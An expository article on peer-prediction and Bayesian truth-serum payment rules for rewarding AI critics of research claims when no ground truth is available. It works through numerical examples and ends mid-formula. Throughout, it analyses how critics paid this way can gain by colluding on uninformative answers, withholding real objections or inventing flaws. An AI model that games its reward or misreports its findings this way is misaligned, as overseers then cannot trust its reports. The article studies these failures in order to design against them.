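# Peer Prediction and Truth-Serum Mechanisms for Rewarding Critics Without Ground Truth

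## The problem of paying a critic whose objection nobody can check

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward people for honest opinions when nobody can look up the right answer. These rules pay each person based on how her report relates to those of others who judged the same thing. The Bayesian truth serum, a close relative, also collects each person's prediction of the others' answers. Researchers devised both in the early 2000s for product ratings and surveys, and have more recently tried them on language models. For a model, the payment is a number it is trained to increase.

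Suppose a journal editor sends a research claim, perhaps a long proof or a statistical result, to several AI critics, and each answers "flawed" or "sound". The reading is cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran AI reviewers over ten psychology papers at prices from under a cent to about $50 a paper, and the best performer cost 30 cents. To check whether a critic was right, a specialist has to work through the claim, and her time costs far more than any sensible reward for the critic. The editor would like to pay for careful reading but has no verified answer to compare with the critics' verdicts.

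Better AI may not close that gap. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to filter out many unreliable ones, and that AI has reduced this labour but has not reduced the labour of checking as much. A reader can often guess from an abstract whether a result is new or important. To judge whether it is valid, she must trace a chain of reasoning through evidence, methods and unstated assumptions, and every later reader must do the same work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave their AI checker 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints, and it reported mistakes in all of them. It took human experts to confirm that the mistakes were real, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

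### Two critics and one claim

The ground truth is the correct answer, where someone can check it. A critic's signal is what it privately concludes from reading, and its report is what it tells the editor, which may be different. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, call a manuscript review honest when the reviewer reports exactly the signal she received, whether or not that signal was right.

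For example, suppose one claim in five is flawed, and a critic sees a flaw with probability 0.6 if there is one and 0.1 if there is none. Suppose also that all the critics know and agree on these figures before they read anything. Game theorists call these shared beliefs a common prior.

When two critics read the same claim and err independently, there are four possible pairs of signals. The probability that both see a flaw is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 (the claim is flawed and both catch it) plus 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 (the claim is sound and both wrongly see a flaw), or 0.08. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

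| | B sees a flaw | B sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A sees a flaw** | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| **A sees none** | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Over 100 claims, an honest critic of this kind raises 20 objections, 12 to flawed claims and 8 to sound ones, and misses another 8 flawed claims. Two in five of its objections are therefore wrong, even though it never lies. It gives the right verdict on 84 claims, uncomfortably close to the 80 that a critic would get right by always answering "sound" without reading anything.

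If critics report honestly, the editor can combine their reports to estimate whether the claim is flawed. If both critics object, the probability of a flaw is 0.9. If only one does, it is 0.4, and if neither does, it is below 0.05. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, the distribution of reported reviews converges on the manuscript's true quality as the number of honest reviews grows. That result requires reviewers to draw their signals independently, so if a hundred critics misread the same step in the same way, combining their honest reports won't correct the mistake.

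### Scoring against the truth, where there is any

If the editor could check the claim afterwards, the standard solution would be to pay the critic by a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster the most, on average, for stating the probability she really believes. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who states a probability q that the claim is flawed receives ln q if it turns out flawed and ln(1 − q) if it turns out sound.

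A critic that has seen a flaw in the example should believe the claim is flawed with probability 0.6, since 12 of its 20 objections are right. Stating 0.6 earns it 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67 on average. Hedging at 0.5 earns −0.69. Exaggerating to 0.9 earns −0.98, because the four cases in ten where the claim is sound then cost a great deal. (The scores are negative, but the editor can add the same constant to every payment without changing which answer is best.)

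Lehmann (2025), in the review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, advises using a rule like this wherever the truth is available. A critic scored against the truth does best by being honest whatever the other critics do, whereas critics scored against one another can collude. Lehmann notes that the truth need not be checked every time, because a small chance of checking only multiplies the expected score by a constant, so honesty stays optimal. An organiser can therefore collect honest forecasts about ten studies as long as somebody may replicate one of them. The stakes shrink with the chance of a check, so the payments would have to grow to compensate.

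Even this fails in some cases, and *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists several. An objective answer may not exist, or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone. It may also depend on the report itself, as when an admissions committee member who rates a student badly can make that rating come true by vetoing the student. An AI critic whose objection gets a claim thrown out is in much the same position.

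### Why paying for agreement fails

When nobody can check an objection, the payment has to depend on the other critics' reports. The obvious rule pays each of two critics a dollar when their answers match. Suppose critic B reports honestly and critic A has just seen a flaw. From the top row of the table, the chance that B has seen one too is 0.08/0.20, or 40%. A therefore expects 40 cents for saying "flawed" and 60 cents for saying "sound". It earns more on average by withholding the objection, even though it believes the claim is more likely flawed than not.

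An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a truthful equilibrium every critic reports its signal, but these two critics have no such equilibrium when they are paid for agreement. Two honest critics agree on 76 claims in a hundred, so each averages 76 cents a claim. A critic that skips the reading and always says "sound" averages 80 cents against an honest partner, so the rule penalises effort as well as honesty. If both critics always say "sound", each earns the full dollar on every claim and would earn nothing on any claim it called "flawed" instead. This is an equilibrium, and the editor learns nothing from it. Two critics that always say "flawed" are also in an equilibrium, at the same pay. Both are uninformative reporting, which means giving the same report whatever the signal.

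The problem gets worse as flaws get rarer. For critics with these error rates, an objection pays under the agreement rule only if the critic is more than 80% sure of the flaw, and seeing a flaw once makes the critic that sure only if more than 40% of claims are flawed. Carvalho and Larson proposed a scheme that rewards plain agreement and in theory keeps reviewers honest. But it assumes that reviewers start with no informative beliefs about what signals to expect, which an editor cannot assume when most submissions are sound.

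Miller and colleagues describe the same problem in online ratings. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for matching the next buyer gives her a reason to hide her complaint. In their numerical example, a rater with a poor impression of a product thinks there is only a 46% chance that the next rater will share it. That is closer to even than the critics' 40%, but paying for agreement would still lead the rater to hide her impression.

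Paying critics for agreement elicits common knowledge, which is what each player knows, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove this in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* and illustrate it with the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", in case the partner knows less about birds. The two critics have even less in common, because neither can rule out any signal for the other. They share only the prior, under which the claim is probably sound. Waggoner and Chen also show that an uninformative equilibrium is virtually impossible to avoid in any scheme without verification, though a designer can still try to make that equilibrium pay badly.

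The payment rule needs a measure that separates informative agreement from empty agreement. The usual one is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. It is the sum, over every pair of reports a and b, of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability of the pair and the ratio compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. For two honest critics in the example, mutual information is about 0.028 in natural-logarithm units, which is small because one report reveals little about the other when critics are this unreliable. For two critics that always say "sound", it is zero, although they never disagree. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) bases payments on mutual information because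 a critic can never increase it by garbling its signal before reporting.

### Missed flaws and spurious objections

Rewarding critics for agreeing with each other eliminates spurious objections only by eliminating all objections. Rewarding every "flawed" verdict would flood the editor with spurious objections. A usable reward has to limit both missed flaws and spurious objections, and real AI critics have high rates of both.

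Missed flaws are easier to count than spurious objections, because a researcher can plant the flaws herself. Litvak planted 100 errors in his ten papers. The best single system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, places where he had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should have noticed. In general, the systems that caught more errors also made more comments. It is unknown how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right, because experts would have had to check each one.

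Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tried to measure both how many errors AI reviewers catch and how many of their objections are false. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. Detection ranged from about 1%, for a small open model trained on conference reviews, to 81%, for GPT-5.5 with long instructions. On clean copies of the papers, most systems' objections were false less than 10% of the time. But among the leading systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. False objections were identified largely by software, using panels of other language models and computer algebra tools. A human checked the judging for only one paper, and only for detection. In *PRISM* (2026), another benchmark of AI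 reviewers, a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported did not exist, compared with about 16% for another system, CycleReviewer.

How much each kind of error matters depends on how many claims are flawed. Suppose the editor sends a specialist only the claims that draw no objection from a critic like those in the example. If one claim in five is flawed, the specialist reads about 1.1 claims for every sound one she finds, so missed flaws add little to her work. If 95% are flawed, as may happen when a machine generates thousands of attempted proofs, she reads more than nine. A spurious objection also does more harm in that setting, because it can discard one of the few sound results. For this reason Nie and colleagues first set a low limit on the share of valid solutions a checker may reject, then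 try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

They also sort proposed errors into finer categories than "flawed" and "sound." An error may be serious enough to invalidate the solution, real but minor, or nonexistent. A critic that reports a minor error as a flaw is honest and correct, but the editor may still be worse off for listening to it.

### Where the idea came from

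This line of work began with online ratings, when a working paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed paying buyers for feedback according to how well it predicted a later buyer's report. Miller and colleagues published a developed version in *Management Science* in 2005. In 2004, Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, for survey questions whose true answers nobody can know. The ESP game dates from the same year and became the model for much paid and unpaid crowd work; by Waggoner and Chen's account, it collected labels for over a hundred million images. A decade later, Carvalho and colleagues ran experiments with incentives for honest peer review. When Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms in 2025, he found only sparse and weak evidence that they make people more truthful, and attributed much of this to rules too complicated for respondents to follow. Work with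 language models began in about 2024, when Lu and co-authors used them for peer prediction in a peer-review setting. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) builds on this work and applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models.

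## Theory: scoring reports on a single question

A rule that rewards plain agreement pays the same dollar for every match, however common the answer. A better rule has to allow for how likely each report was beforehand, which the editor can't learn from the critics' answers alone. In *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, Radanovic and Faltings (2018) cite their earlier proof that no rule can make honesty an equilibrium for every set of shared beliefs if it collects only an answer to a single question and uses no knowledge of the respondents' beliefs.

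Each rule in this section therefore adds a requirement. The 2005 peer-prediction method requires the editor to know the prior. The Bayesian truth serum and its small-group version, Robust BTS, require each critic to give a forecast as well as an answer. The Peer Truth Serum needs only a running tally of past answers, but it works only if the critics' beliefs respond to evidence in a particular way.

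### Turning a report into a forecast

A critic's signal is evidence about what the next critic will see. In the running example, a critic that has seen a flaw puts the chance that a second critic has seen one at 40%, and a critic that has seen none should put it at 0.12/0.80, or 15%. An editor who knows the table can do this arithmetic for the critics, as the method of Miller and colleagues requires.

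The editor asks each critic to report "flawed" or "sound", and for each critic picks another as the reference. The editor then converts the critic's report into a forecast of the reference's report. "Flawed" becomes a forecast of 40% "flawed" and 60% "sound", and "sound" becomes a forecast of 15% "flawed" and 85% "sound". The editor scores this forecast against the reference's actual report with the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper.

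Suppose a critic has seen a flaw and expects its reference to be honest. If it says "flawed", its expected score is 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6, or −0.673. If it says "sound", its expected score is 0.4 × ln 0.15 + 0.6 × ln 0.85, or −0.856. The critic therefore expects a higher score for raising the objection, even though it thinks the reference will probably say "sound". A critic that has seen no flaw expects a score of −0.423 for truthfully saying "sound" and −0.572 for inventing an objection.

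Miller and colleagues prove that this works in general. Each report the critic can make corresponds to a forecast about its reference, and the honest report corresponds to the forecast the critic believes. Because the scoring rule is proper, the honest report earns the most on average. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, which means that a critic who departs from it alone expects to earn less. The proof requires that different signals lead to different beliefs about the reference, a condition they call stochastic relevance. The condition holds here because 40% differs from 15%. They show that it fails only when the probabilities happen to make two of these beliefs identical.

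Two critics are enough for the guarantee. Miller and colleagues assume at least three because they also want the payments to add up to zero, which they achieve by charging each critic another critic's score, chosen so that the charged critic's own report can't affect it. If critics report in sequence and see earlier reports, each can be scored against the next, but the last critic has no one to be scored against and so no reason to be honest. The critic before that then has no reliable report to be scored against, and the same problem carries back to the first critic. Holding back the final three reports and scoring each of those three critics against another of the three solves this.

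#### What the payments cost

Miller and colleagues encourage effort by multiplying every score by the same positive number, which keeps honest reporting optimal. In the example, a critic that reads the claim and reports honestly averages −0.473 against an honest reference, while one that says "sound" without reading averages −0.509. Reading raises the average score by only 0.037 per claim because one unreliable critic's report is weak evidence of what another will report.

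Suppose reading costs the critic 30 cents, the price per paper of the best system in Litvak's comparison. The editor must then multiply every score by about $8.18 for reading to pay for itself, which turns the worst possible score, ln 0.15, into a penalty of $15.52. To ensure that no critic ever owes money, the editor must add $15.52 to every payment, and an honest critic then averages $11.65 a claim for 30 cents' worth of reading. Charging critics for one another's scores would remove most of this expense, but some critics would then owe money on some claims.

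This is partly due to the logarithmic rule, whose penalties grow without limit as a forecast approaches zero. Miller and colleagues compare it with two other proper rules, the quadratic and the spherical, whose payments stay within fixed bounds, and find that none is clearly best. When signals follow a normal distribution, the logarithmic rule induces a given effort with the least variation in payments, but the range of those payments is infinite.

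#### What the editor has to know

The editor needs to know how often claims are flawed, and how often critics see flaws in flawed claims and in sound ones. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. The critics also have to accept the figures, because a critic that disagrees with them will choose the report whose forecast is closer to its own belief, whether or not that report is truthful.

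The running example shows how much error in the assumed flaw rate the method tolerates. With the table built for one flawed claim in five, saying "flawed" earns a higher expected score whenever a critic puts the chance that its reference will object above about 26%. Suppose the critics know that only one claim in twenty is flawed. A critic that sees a flaw then puts the chance that its reference saw one at 22%, so it withholds the objection. If the critics know that 60% of claims are flawed, a critic that found nothing puts the chance at 30%, so it reports a flaw it did not see. Honest reporting scores best as long as the true rate lies between about 7% and 52%. That is a comfortable margin for a journal with a steady stream of submissions, but not for an editor who starts receiving machine-generated proofs.

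As a partial remedy, Miller and colleagues propose that critics also report any private beliefs about the prior, so the editor can use them in the forecast. Critics should report these beliefs before they read the claim, because afterwards it is hard to separate what they expected from what they found.

#### Always saying "sound"

Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the 2005 method, but so is uninformative reporting. If both critics always say "sound", the editor uses each report to forecast an 85% chance that the other critic says "sound", which it does. Each critic then receives ln 0.85, or −0.163, while honest critics average −0.473. A critic that switches to "flawed" receives ln 0.6, or −0.511, so neither has a reason to change. In the dollar version above, two critics that never read anything each collect $14.19 a claim, compared with $11.65 for two honest ones, and they also save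 the 30 cents that reading costs.

Always saying "flawed" is also an equilibrium, but it scores only ln 0.4, or −0.916, which is worse than honesty. Switching to the quadratic rule does not help the editor, because silence scores 0.98 and honesty 0.85 on a version scaled from 0 to 1.

Two critics that always say "sound" earn more than two honest critics, even though their reports give no information. Kong and Schoenebeck relate the logarithmic rule to mutual information, which helps explain why. Suppose the editor subtracts from each payment the logarithm of the reference report's overall frequency, which is 20% for "flawed" and 80% for "sound". The critic can't influence that amount, so its incentives don't change. Two honest critics now average exactly their mutual information, 0.028, while two that always say "sound" average ln(0.85/0.80), or 0.061, and two that always say "flawed" average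 ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.693. Garbling reports can never raise the true mutual information, but it can raise these payments because the editor calculates them from a table that describes honest critics.

Kong and Schoenebeck list later versions of the method that reward honest reporting more than competing equilibria. One, by Kong and other co-authors, rewards it strictly more than every other equilibrium, but the editor still has to know the prior, and the proof covers only questions with two possible answers.

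### Asking for a forecast instead of knowing the prior

With Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), the editor does not need to know the table. Each critic reports its answer and a forecast of the share of critics who will give each answer. The editor does not have to work out what a critic with a given signal would expect, because the critics state it themselves.

The payment has two parts. Write x̄ₖ for the share of critics who gave answer k, and ȳₖ for the geometric mean of all the critics' forecasts of that share (the average of their logarithms, converted back). A critic that answered k receives

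information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ).

This is positive when the answer is more common than the critics collectively forecast, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common". *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011), which uses BTS to divide a reward among members of a team, gives the example of an answer that half the group endorses. It scores well if the forecasts averaged 25% and badly if they averaged 75%.

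For its forecast, in which it gave answer k a share yₖ, the critic receives

prediction score = Σₖ x̄ₖ × ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ).

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise, so the best forecast is an honest one. The total payment is the information score plus a positive weight times the prediction score, and the designer chooses the weight.

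#### Why an unpopular objection pays

Suppose a very large number of critics read the claim in the running example, and all answer and forecast honestly. Those who see a flaw forecast that 40% of critics will say "flawed", and those who see none forecast 15%.

| | Claim is flawed | Claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Share who say "flawed"** | 60% | 10% |
| **Mean forecast for "flawed"** | 27% | 17% |
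| **Information score for "flawed"** | +0.798 | −0.504 |
| **Share who say "sound"** | 40% | 90% |
| **Mean forecast for "sound"** | 69% | 82% |
| **Information score for "sound"** | −0.545 | +0.092 |

A critic that has seen a flaw believes the claim is flawed with probability 0.6. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.798 − 0.4 × 0.504 = +0.277 for saying "flawed" and −0.290 for saying "sound", so it does better by objecting even though it expects only 40% of the others to share the objection. A critic that has seen no flaw believes the claim is flawed with probability 0.1. Its expected score is +0.028 for "sound" and −0.373 for "flawed".

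This is because a critic's own signal shifts its view of everyone else. A critic that saw a flaw infers that flaws in this claim are easier to see. It expects the others, most of whom have not seen one, to make forecasts that underestimate the share of critics who did. Carvalho and Larson connect this with the false consensus effect, the tendency of people to overestimate how many others agree with them. But a Bayesian reasoner is right to use its own opinion this way, because that opinion is evidence about what others think.

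It is possible to see exactly where the incentive comes from. When critics are numerous and honest, Bayes' rule allows the information score for answer k to be split in two:

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) = ln[P(t | k) / P(t)] − Σⱼ P(j | t) × ln[P(j | k) / P(j)].

Here t is the true state of the claim, flawed or sound, and j runs over the signals another critic might have. The term before the minus sign is the logarithmic score a critic would get for predicting whether the claim is flawed if the editor had checked. The term after it is the average payment for predicting a peer in the version of the 2005 method that subtracts the baseline.

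A critic that saw a flaw and says "sound" is in effect claiming that the chance of a flaw is 10% when it believes 60%. This lowers its expected score by 0.751 on the part about the claim. It also predicts its peers less well, by 0.183, but the formula subtracts that part, so its score rises by 0.183. The net loss is 0.567, the gap between +0.277 and −0.290. Lying can never raise the critic's expected score here, because a peer's signal is only a noisy indication of whether the claim is flawed. A wrong belief about the claim therefore always lowers the score by at least as much as the resulting wrong belief about peers raises it.

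So the editor can pay critics almost as if the truth were available, without anyone looking it up, because the shares in a large, honest population reveal it. Strictly, the shares reveal whatever determines how many critics see a flaw. We can equate this with the claim's actual state only because the critics in the example err independently.

#### What BTS assumes

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest forecasts together form a strict equilibrium when the population is infinite, and that no other equilibrium pays the respondents more in total. The editor doesn't have to know the prior, but the critics must share one, update by Bayes' rule, care only about their average payment, and hold different beliefs after different signals. Carvalho and Larson regard the need for a large population as by far the most demanding condition.

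Always saying "sound" no longer beats honesty. If every critic says "sound" and forecasts that everybody will, the shares equal the forecasts and each critic scores zero on both parts. Honest critics average +0.078 on the information score and −0.078 on the prediction score. These cancel because, with a weight of 1 on the prediction score, the payments add up to zero whatever anyone reports. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point this out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, where they use the score as a training reward for a language model. With a weight below 1, honest critics earn more on average than critics who all say "sound".

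The proof needs many critics because x̄ₖ and ȳₖ must be stable. With thousands of critics, one answer barely changes either, and the share of objections is close to 60% or 10%. With a handful, the share depends on chance and on the correction the designer uses to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that BTS can reward lying with so few respondents. In their example, each of three respondents has a high or low signal, and one with a high signal believes there is a 76% chance that another does too. She expects a total score of −0.45 if she reports her signal honestly, but +0.30 if she reports "low" and keeps the same forecast.

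With three critics, the running example goes wrong in the opposite direction. Prelec's formula for finite groups, as Witkowski and Parkes give it, adds one imaginary report of each answer to the real ones. Here each comparison uses only one real report, so the share of "flawed" can never fall below a third. Most critics forecast 15%, so "flawed" looks surprisingly common even when nobody has said it. If the others are honest, a critic that found nothing expects about +0.76 per comparison for saying "flawed" and −0.29 for saying "sound", so it does better by inventing a flaw. By the same formula, an honest "sound" has the higher expected score only with at least thirteen critics.

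The editor cannot calculate the number because it depends on the prior, which the editor by design does not know. BTS also gives a critic a score of minus infinity if it forecasts 0% for an answer that somebody gives. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by moving every forecast and share slightly away from 0 and 1, and they say the designer can make the resulting distortion of incentives as small as desired.

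### Honest answers from three critics

Witkowski and Parkes first published a fix in 2012. Their Robust BTS collects the same two reports as BTS and, like BTS, doesn't require the editor to know the prior, but it makes honesty a strict equilibrium for any group of three or more. It works only for questions with two possible answers.

The payment to each critic A depends on two other critics, B and C. The editor takes B's forecast of the share of "flawed" reports and moves it up if A said "flawed" and down if A said "sound". The size of the move is B's forecast or one minus B's forecast, whichever is smaller, which is the largest step that can go either way without leaving the range from 0 to 1. The editor then uses the shifted forecast, y, as the probability that C says "flawed" and pays A by the quadratic rule, which gives 2y − y² if C says "flawed" and 1 − y² if C says "sound". A also receives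 a second payment by the same rule for its own forecast of C's answer.

For example, if B saw a flaw, B forecasts 40%. An objection from A raises this to 80%, and a report of "sound" lowers it to 0%. If B saw no flaw, B forecasts 15%, which an objection from A raises to 30% and a report of "sound" lowers to 0%.

This works because the quadratic rule penalizes distance from A's belief. If A believes the chance of "flawed" is p and the editor uses a forecast y, A's expected payment is exactly (y − p)² below its maximum, so A wants the shifted forecast to land as close as possible to p. Suppose A has seen a flaw. If it also knew B's signal, it would put C's chance of seeing a flaw above B's forecast, because it would have one more piece of evidence than B. In the example, A's belief would be 55% against B's 40%, or 30% against B's 15%, depending on B's signal. The upward and downward shifts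 are equally large, so the upward one ends nearer to A's belief in both cases, and A doesn't need to know B's signal to choose it. If A has seen no flaw, its belief would be below B's forecast in both cases, so moving down is better.

On the running example, a critic that has seen a flaw expects 0.75 for its answer if it says "flawed" and 0.60 if it says "sound". A critic that has seen none expects 0.85 for "sound" and about 0.81 for "flawed". The second margin is small because learning that another critic also found nothing barely changes a critic's estimate. Together, the two put the chance that C sees a flaw at 12%, slightly below the 15% that B forecast.

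Payments under Robust BTS range from 0 to 2, even when a critic forecasts 0%, so no critic ever owes money. Witkowski and Parkes also consider it easier to analyse than the original BTS. But they prove only that honesty is an equilibrium, and Kong and Schoenebeck note that the successors to BTS for small groups have no analysis of the other equilibria.

In the example, critics can earn more by coordinating than by being honest. If every critic says "sound" and forecasts 0% "flawed", B's forecast is 0 and there is no room to shift it, so A's answer no longer matters. Every critic then receives the maximum payment of 2, while honest critics average about 1.68. They also receive 2 if they all say "flawed" and forecast 100%. The original BTS needs many critics, but under it they don't earn more by all saying "sound" than by being honest. Robust BTS works with three critics but lacks that protection.

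### Paying more for matching on a rare answer

When an editor asks for forecasts, critics have to give a number for every possible answer, and categories finer than "flawed" and "sound" require more numbers. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) ask only for the answer. The editor keeps a public tally of all past reports. When two critics' answers match, each receives a constant divided by P(x), the share of past reports that gave answer x. When the answers differ, neither receives anything, though the editor may add a fixed amount to every payment.

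With a constant of 1 and a tally that is 20% "flawed", a match on "flawed" pays 5 and a match on "sound" pays 1.25. Suppose a critic that has seen a flaw gives its peer a 0.4 chance of reporting "flawed". It expects 2 (0.4 × 5) for reporting "flawed" and 0.75 (0.6 × 1.25) for reporting "sound". A critic that has seen no flaw expects about 1.06 for "sound" and 0.75 for "flawed". The rule pays critics for agreeing, with higher payments for rarer answers, and needs as few as two critics a round.

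The guarantee depends on how beliefs move. Faltings and colleagues call a critic's beliefs self-predicting if seeing an answer raises its estimated probability proportionally more than that of any other answer. Write P(x) for the probability a critic gives to another critic's having signal x before reading, and P(x | o) for the probability after having signal o itself. Then the condition is

P(o | o) / P(o) > P(x | o) / P(x), for every x other than o.

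If this holds, and the tally is close to the critics' common prior, honesty is a strict equilibrium. In the example, a critic that sees a flaw meets the condition because it doubles its estimate for "flawed", from 20% to 40%, and cuts its estimate for "sound" from 80% to 60%. Plain agreement needs a stronger condition, which Faltings and colleagues call self-dominating, in which the critic must think its own answer is the most likely one for a peer. The critic that sees a flaw doesn't meet this condition, because it still thinks a peer is more likely to answer "sound".

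The critics must start with the same expectations, but they may differ in how much they learn from what they see. This is an advantage over the 2005 method, which requires the critics' conclusions to match the ones in the editor's table. With the tally at 20%, a critic who sees a flaw should report it if their estimate rises above 20%, whether to 25% or to 60%.

With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever seeing an answer makes a critic think others are more likely to see it, but with three it can fail. Suppose the answers are "serious error", "minor error" and "sound", and that they make up 5%, 25% and 70% of past reports. A critic that has found a minor error may think that others are 40% likely to report a minor error and 10% likely to report a serious one, perhaps because the two kinds tend to occur in the same claims. Its estimate for "minor error" is 1.6 times that answer's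 share of past reports, while its estimate for "serious error" is twice that answer's share, so the critic earns more by reporting the error as serious. An editor who wants critics to separate serious from minor errors, as Nie and colleagues do, would have to worry about this case.

#### When the tally is wrong

Whether critics report honestly also depends on the tally. Faltings and colleagues suggest starting it with small equal counts if the editor has no better estimate. With two answers, each then has a 50% share, so the premium for rarity disappears and the rule becomes the agreement rule, under which a critic that has seen a flaw should say "sound". In the example, honesty is an equilibrium only while the tally's share for "flawed" is between 15% and 40%. Above 40%, the reward for matching on "flawed" is too small, and critics that see flaws withhold them. Below 15%, it is so large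 that critics that found nothing claim to have seen flaws.

According to Faltings and colleagues, the tally approaches the true distribution as reports accumulate. In the example, this takes some luck. The share of "flawed" reports starts at 50% and falls because the critics all say "sound". After enough rounds it drops below 40%, where honesty is an equilibrium again. But a critic whose peers all still say "sound" gains nothing by saying "flawed", since no peer's report will match. If the critics keep saying "sound" until the share falls below 15%, honesty again stops being an equilibrium.

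Radanovic and Faltings have another way of finding a usable tally. Honest critics disagree often, while critics who all give the same answer never disagree, apart from a few who answer at random, so the rate of disagreement indicates whether critics are being honest. The editor tries several values of the tally on successive groups of critics and gradually favours those that produce the most disagreement. Radanovic and Faltings prove that the number of dishonest reports during this search can be limited to growing as the logarithm of the number of critics, so their share shrinks towards zero, and that no rule with such limited knowledge can do better. They assume that a group will answer honestly if honest answers would pay it best.

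On the running example, the Peer Truth Serum pays honest critics 0.08 × 5 + 0.68 × 1.25, or 1.25 a claim. Critics that always say "sound" also receive 1.25, without the effort of reading, though the exact tie is a coincidence of the figures. Critics that always say "flawed" receive 5. The mechanism pays more for rarer reports, which encourages honest objections but also makes always saying "flawed" the most profitable equilibrium. Faltings and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that critics don't collude and that each takes part only once, but neither assumption suits an AI critic that reads thousands of claims.

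The table compares the rules, and its last column gives the average score per claim in the running example, before scaling, for honest critics and for critics that always say "sound". For BTS, the column gives only the information score, because the full payments always add up to zero when the prediction score has a weight of 1.

| Rule | Each critic reports | Prior | Critics needed | Guarantee | Honest / always "sound" |
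|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer prediction (2005)** | An answer | Shared by the critics and known to the editor | 2, or 3 to balance the budget | Honesty is a strict equilibrium | −0.47 / −0.16 |
| **Bayesian truth serum (2004)** | An answer and a forecast | Shared by the critics, unknown to the editor | A large number, which depends on the prior | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more in total | 0.08 / 0 |
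| **Robust BTS (2012)** | One of two answers and a forecast | Shared by the critics, unknown to the editor | 3 | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and no payment is negative | 1.68 / 2 |
| **Peer Truth Serum (2017)** | An answer | Shared by the critics and close to the public tally | 2 a round | Honesty is a strict equilibrium if beliefs are self-predicting | 1.25 / 1.25 |

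## Theory: scoring reports across many questions

The rules for scoring reports on a single claim need a known prior, a forecast or a tally because a few verdicts don't show how much agreement to expect by chance. An editor who sends the same critics a batch of claims can estimate chance agreement from their reports on the other claims. Multi-task mechanisms use this estimate, and critics report only their verdicts.

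### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced the approach for questions with two possible answers. It rewards a critic for agreeing with a peer on the same question and subtracts a measure of how often the two would agree by chance. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that needs only two critics and three claims. Both critics read all three claims. The editor secretly picks one as the bonus, then takes critic A's report on another claim and critic B's report on the third. Each critic gains a dollar if the two agree on the bonus claim, and loses a dollar if their reports on the two different claims match.

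In the running example, honest critics agree with probability 0.76 on the same claim and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 on two different claims, so they earn 8 cents on average. Two critics that always say "sound" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. A critic that always says "sound" and is paired with an honest partner also averages nothing (0.80 − 0.80), although it earned more than an honest critic when critics were paid for plain agreement.

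The subtraction also protects a critic whose view is in the minority. Suppose a critic sees a flaw in a claim but doesn't know whether the editor will use its report for the bonus or the penalty. "Flawed" would match an honest peer 40% of the time as the bonus and 20% as the penalty, which puts it 20 points ahead. A false "sound" would match 60% of the time as the bonus and 80% as the penalty, which puts it 20 points behind. For a critic that found nothing, "sound" comes out 5 points ahead. This works only if critics don't know which claim is the bonus. A critic that knew could say "sound" there and "flawed" everywhere else, and would average 60 cents without reading anything.

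If the editor uses each claim in the batch as the bonus in turn, she has to multiply the payments by 3.75 to cover 30 cents of reading per claim. Adding $3.75 to each payment keeps any critic from owing money, and honest critics then average $4.05 a claim, compared with $11.65 under the 2005 method. If neither critic reads, each gets $3.75 a claim, which is what honest critics keep after paying for their reading, so any larger multiplier makes reading the better choice.

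Individual payments are noisy. Each is −1, 0 or 1 before scaling, with a standard deviation of about 0.63 around the average of 0.08, so an editor would need around 250 bonus claims, each with its own penalty claims, before an honest critic's average stood two standard errors above zero. The average also depends on how good the critics are and how common flaws are. When critics err independently, it equals

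2 × p(1 − p) × (d_A − f_A) × (d_B − f_B),

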